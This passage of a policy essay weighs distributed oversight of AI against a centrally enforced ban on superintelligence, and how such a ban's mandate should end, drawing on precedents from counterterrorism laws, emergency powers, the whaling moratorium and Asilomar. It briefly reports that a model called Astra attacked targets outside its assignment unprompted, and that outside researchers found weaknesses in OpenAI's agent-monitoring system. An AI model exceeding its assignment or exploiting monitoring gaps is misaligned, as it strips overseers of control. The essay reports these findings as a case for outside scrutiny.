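The best argument for distributed oversight is that outsiders find problems that insiders miss. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new weaknesses. Britain's institute found that Astra would attack targets outside its assignment without being asked. If a single government office had done all the testing, a mistake or a political order there could have hidden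 such results from everyone else.

Most of the failures also involved bodies that had very little power to begin with. The evaluators have no legal right to enter, and the OpenAI board had no control over the staff. The attorneys general had legal authority and got results. So supporters can argue that nobody has yet tried distributed oversight properly, and that legislators could fix much of what went wrong.

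The case against shared control is that no overseer in these cases has stopped a determined party that had the staff, money and computers. The attorneys general changed a corporate structure, but they didn't stop a model. Britain regained its access because Washington agreed to it, whereas a ban has to work against people who don't agree. Weak oversight may also do harm if a legislator hears that a company has auditors and a board committee and concludes that no law is needed.

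Apollo's four-month assessment would take about as long as the 145-day hidden training run in the earlier example. That delay doesn't matter much for studying how a company trains its models, but it would be far too long for stopping a training run in an emergency.

Distributed oversight has been fairly good at detecting violations but poor at stopping them. The members most likely to stop a violator are those that already control something it needs, such as a court that can seize assets or a country that makes chipmaking machines. Giving them a clear legal duty before an emergency would help.

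### How a mandate ends

Even a well-run enforcer might keep its powers after the reason for them has gone. Lawmakers often try to prevent this with an expiry date, but governments tend to renew temporary powers. Parliament passed Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days of the Birmingham pub bombings of 1974. The act was due to expire after six months, but Parliament kept renewing or replacing it until a permanent law took over in 2001. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

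One reason officials renew these powers is that they fear blame. If they let a power lapse and an attack follows, everyone will know who ended it, while few people notice the harm done by keeping it. The agency that holds the power also has staff and a budget to defend. An AI ban would also be hard to evaluate. If nobody built a superintelligence for 20 years, supporters would conclude that the ban was working, and opponents would conclude that the danger had been exaggerated. Companies allowed to keep selling their existing models might also like a freeze that protected them from new competitors.

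An expiry date is a weak check on a power when the person who holds the power can extend it alone. Under an American law of 1976, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents have renewed Jimmy Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran every year since. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto that vote.

Giving a separate body the power to renew a ban creates the opposite danger, that the ban will lapse, as the panel on North Korea did. Suppose a ban needs a renewal vote every year, and each vote has a 95 percent chance of passing. The chance that the ban lasts 20 years is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. If the vote were held every five years with the same chance of passing, the ban would need to survive only four votes, counting the one at the end of year 20, and its chance of lasting would rise to about 81 percent.

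The alternative is to let a ban continue until someone shows that it is no longer needed. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to halt commercial whaling, and promised to assess the effects and consider changing the rule by 1990. Lifting the halt takes three-quarters of the votes, and it is still in force. Conservationists consider this a success. Japan, which thought some whale populations had recovered enough for hunting, left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. A strict rule for lifting a ban can protect it from a temporary shift in opinion, but a member that sees no prospect of lifting it may leave.

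Biology offers a more encouraging precedent. In 1974 leading scientists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms. At a conference in Asilomar, California, the next year, they agreed to let most of the work resume with precautions matched to the risk of each experiment. The U.S. government issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as the feared accidents did not happen. But scientists could learn about the danger by doing small experiments in secure laboratories, whereas an experiment that settled whether superintelligence is dangerous might kill everyone.

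The Future of Life Institute's conditions for lifting a prohibition are strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work is safe, but they don't specify who would decide whether that consensus existed. A council of governments might ignore the scientists, and the scientists might disagree for decades. The people who understood the problem best might also work for the enforcer, or hope to profit when the ban ended. The Sanders bill's freeze has a more concrete end, since it lasts until the new department is fully staffed and has its safety rules in place. That gives the department a good deal of control over when the freeze ends, though Congress could also prolong it by refusing to pay for the staff.

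A treaty could keep the ban on superintelligence in force by default and require a large majority to lift it, because an accidental lapse might be irreversible. The enforcing agency's most intrusive powers, such as interviewing researchers or searching private computers, could instead expire every year or two unless outside legislatures renewed them. If a renewal failed, the ban would remain but be harder to enforce, and the legislatures could restore the power later. This would work only while the agency still had to obey the legislatures.
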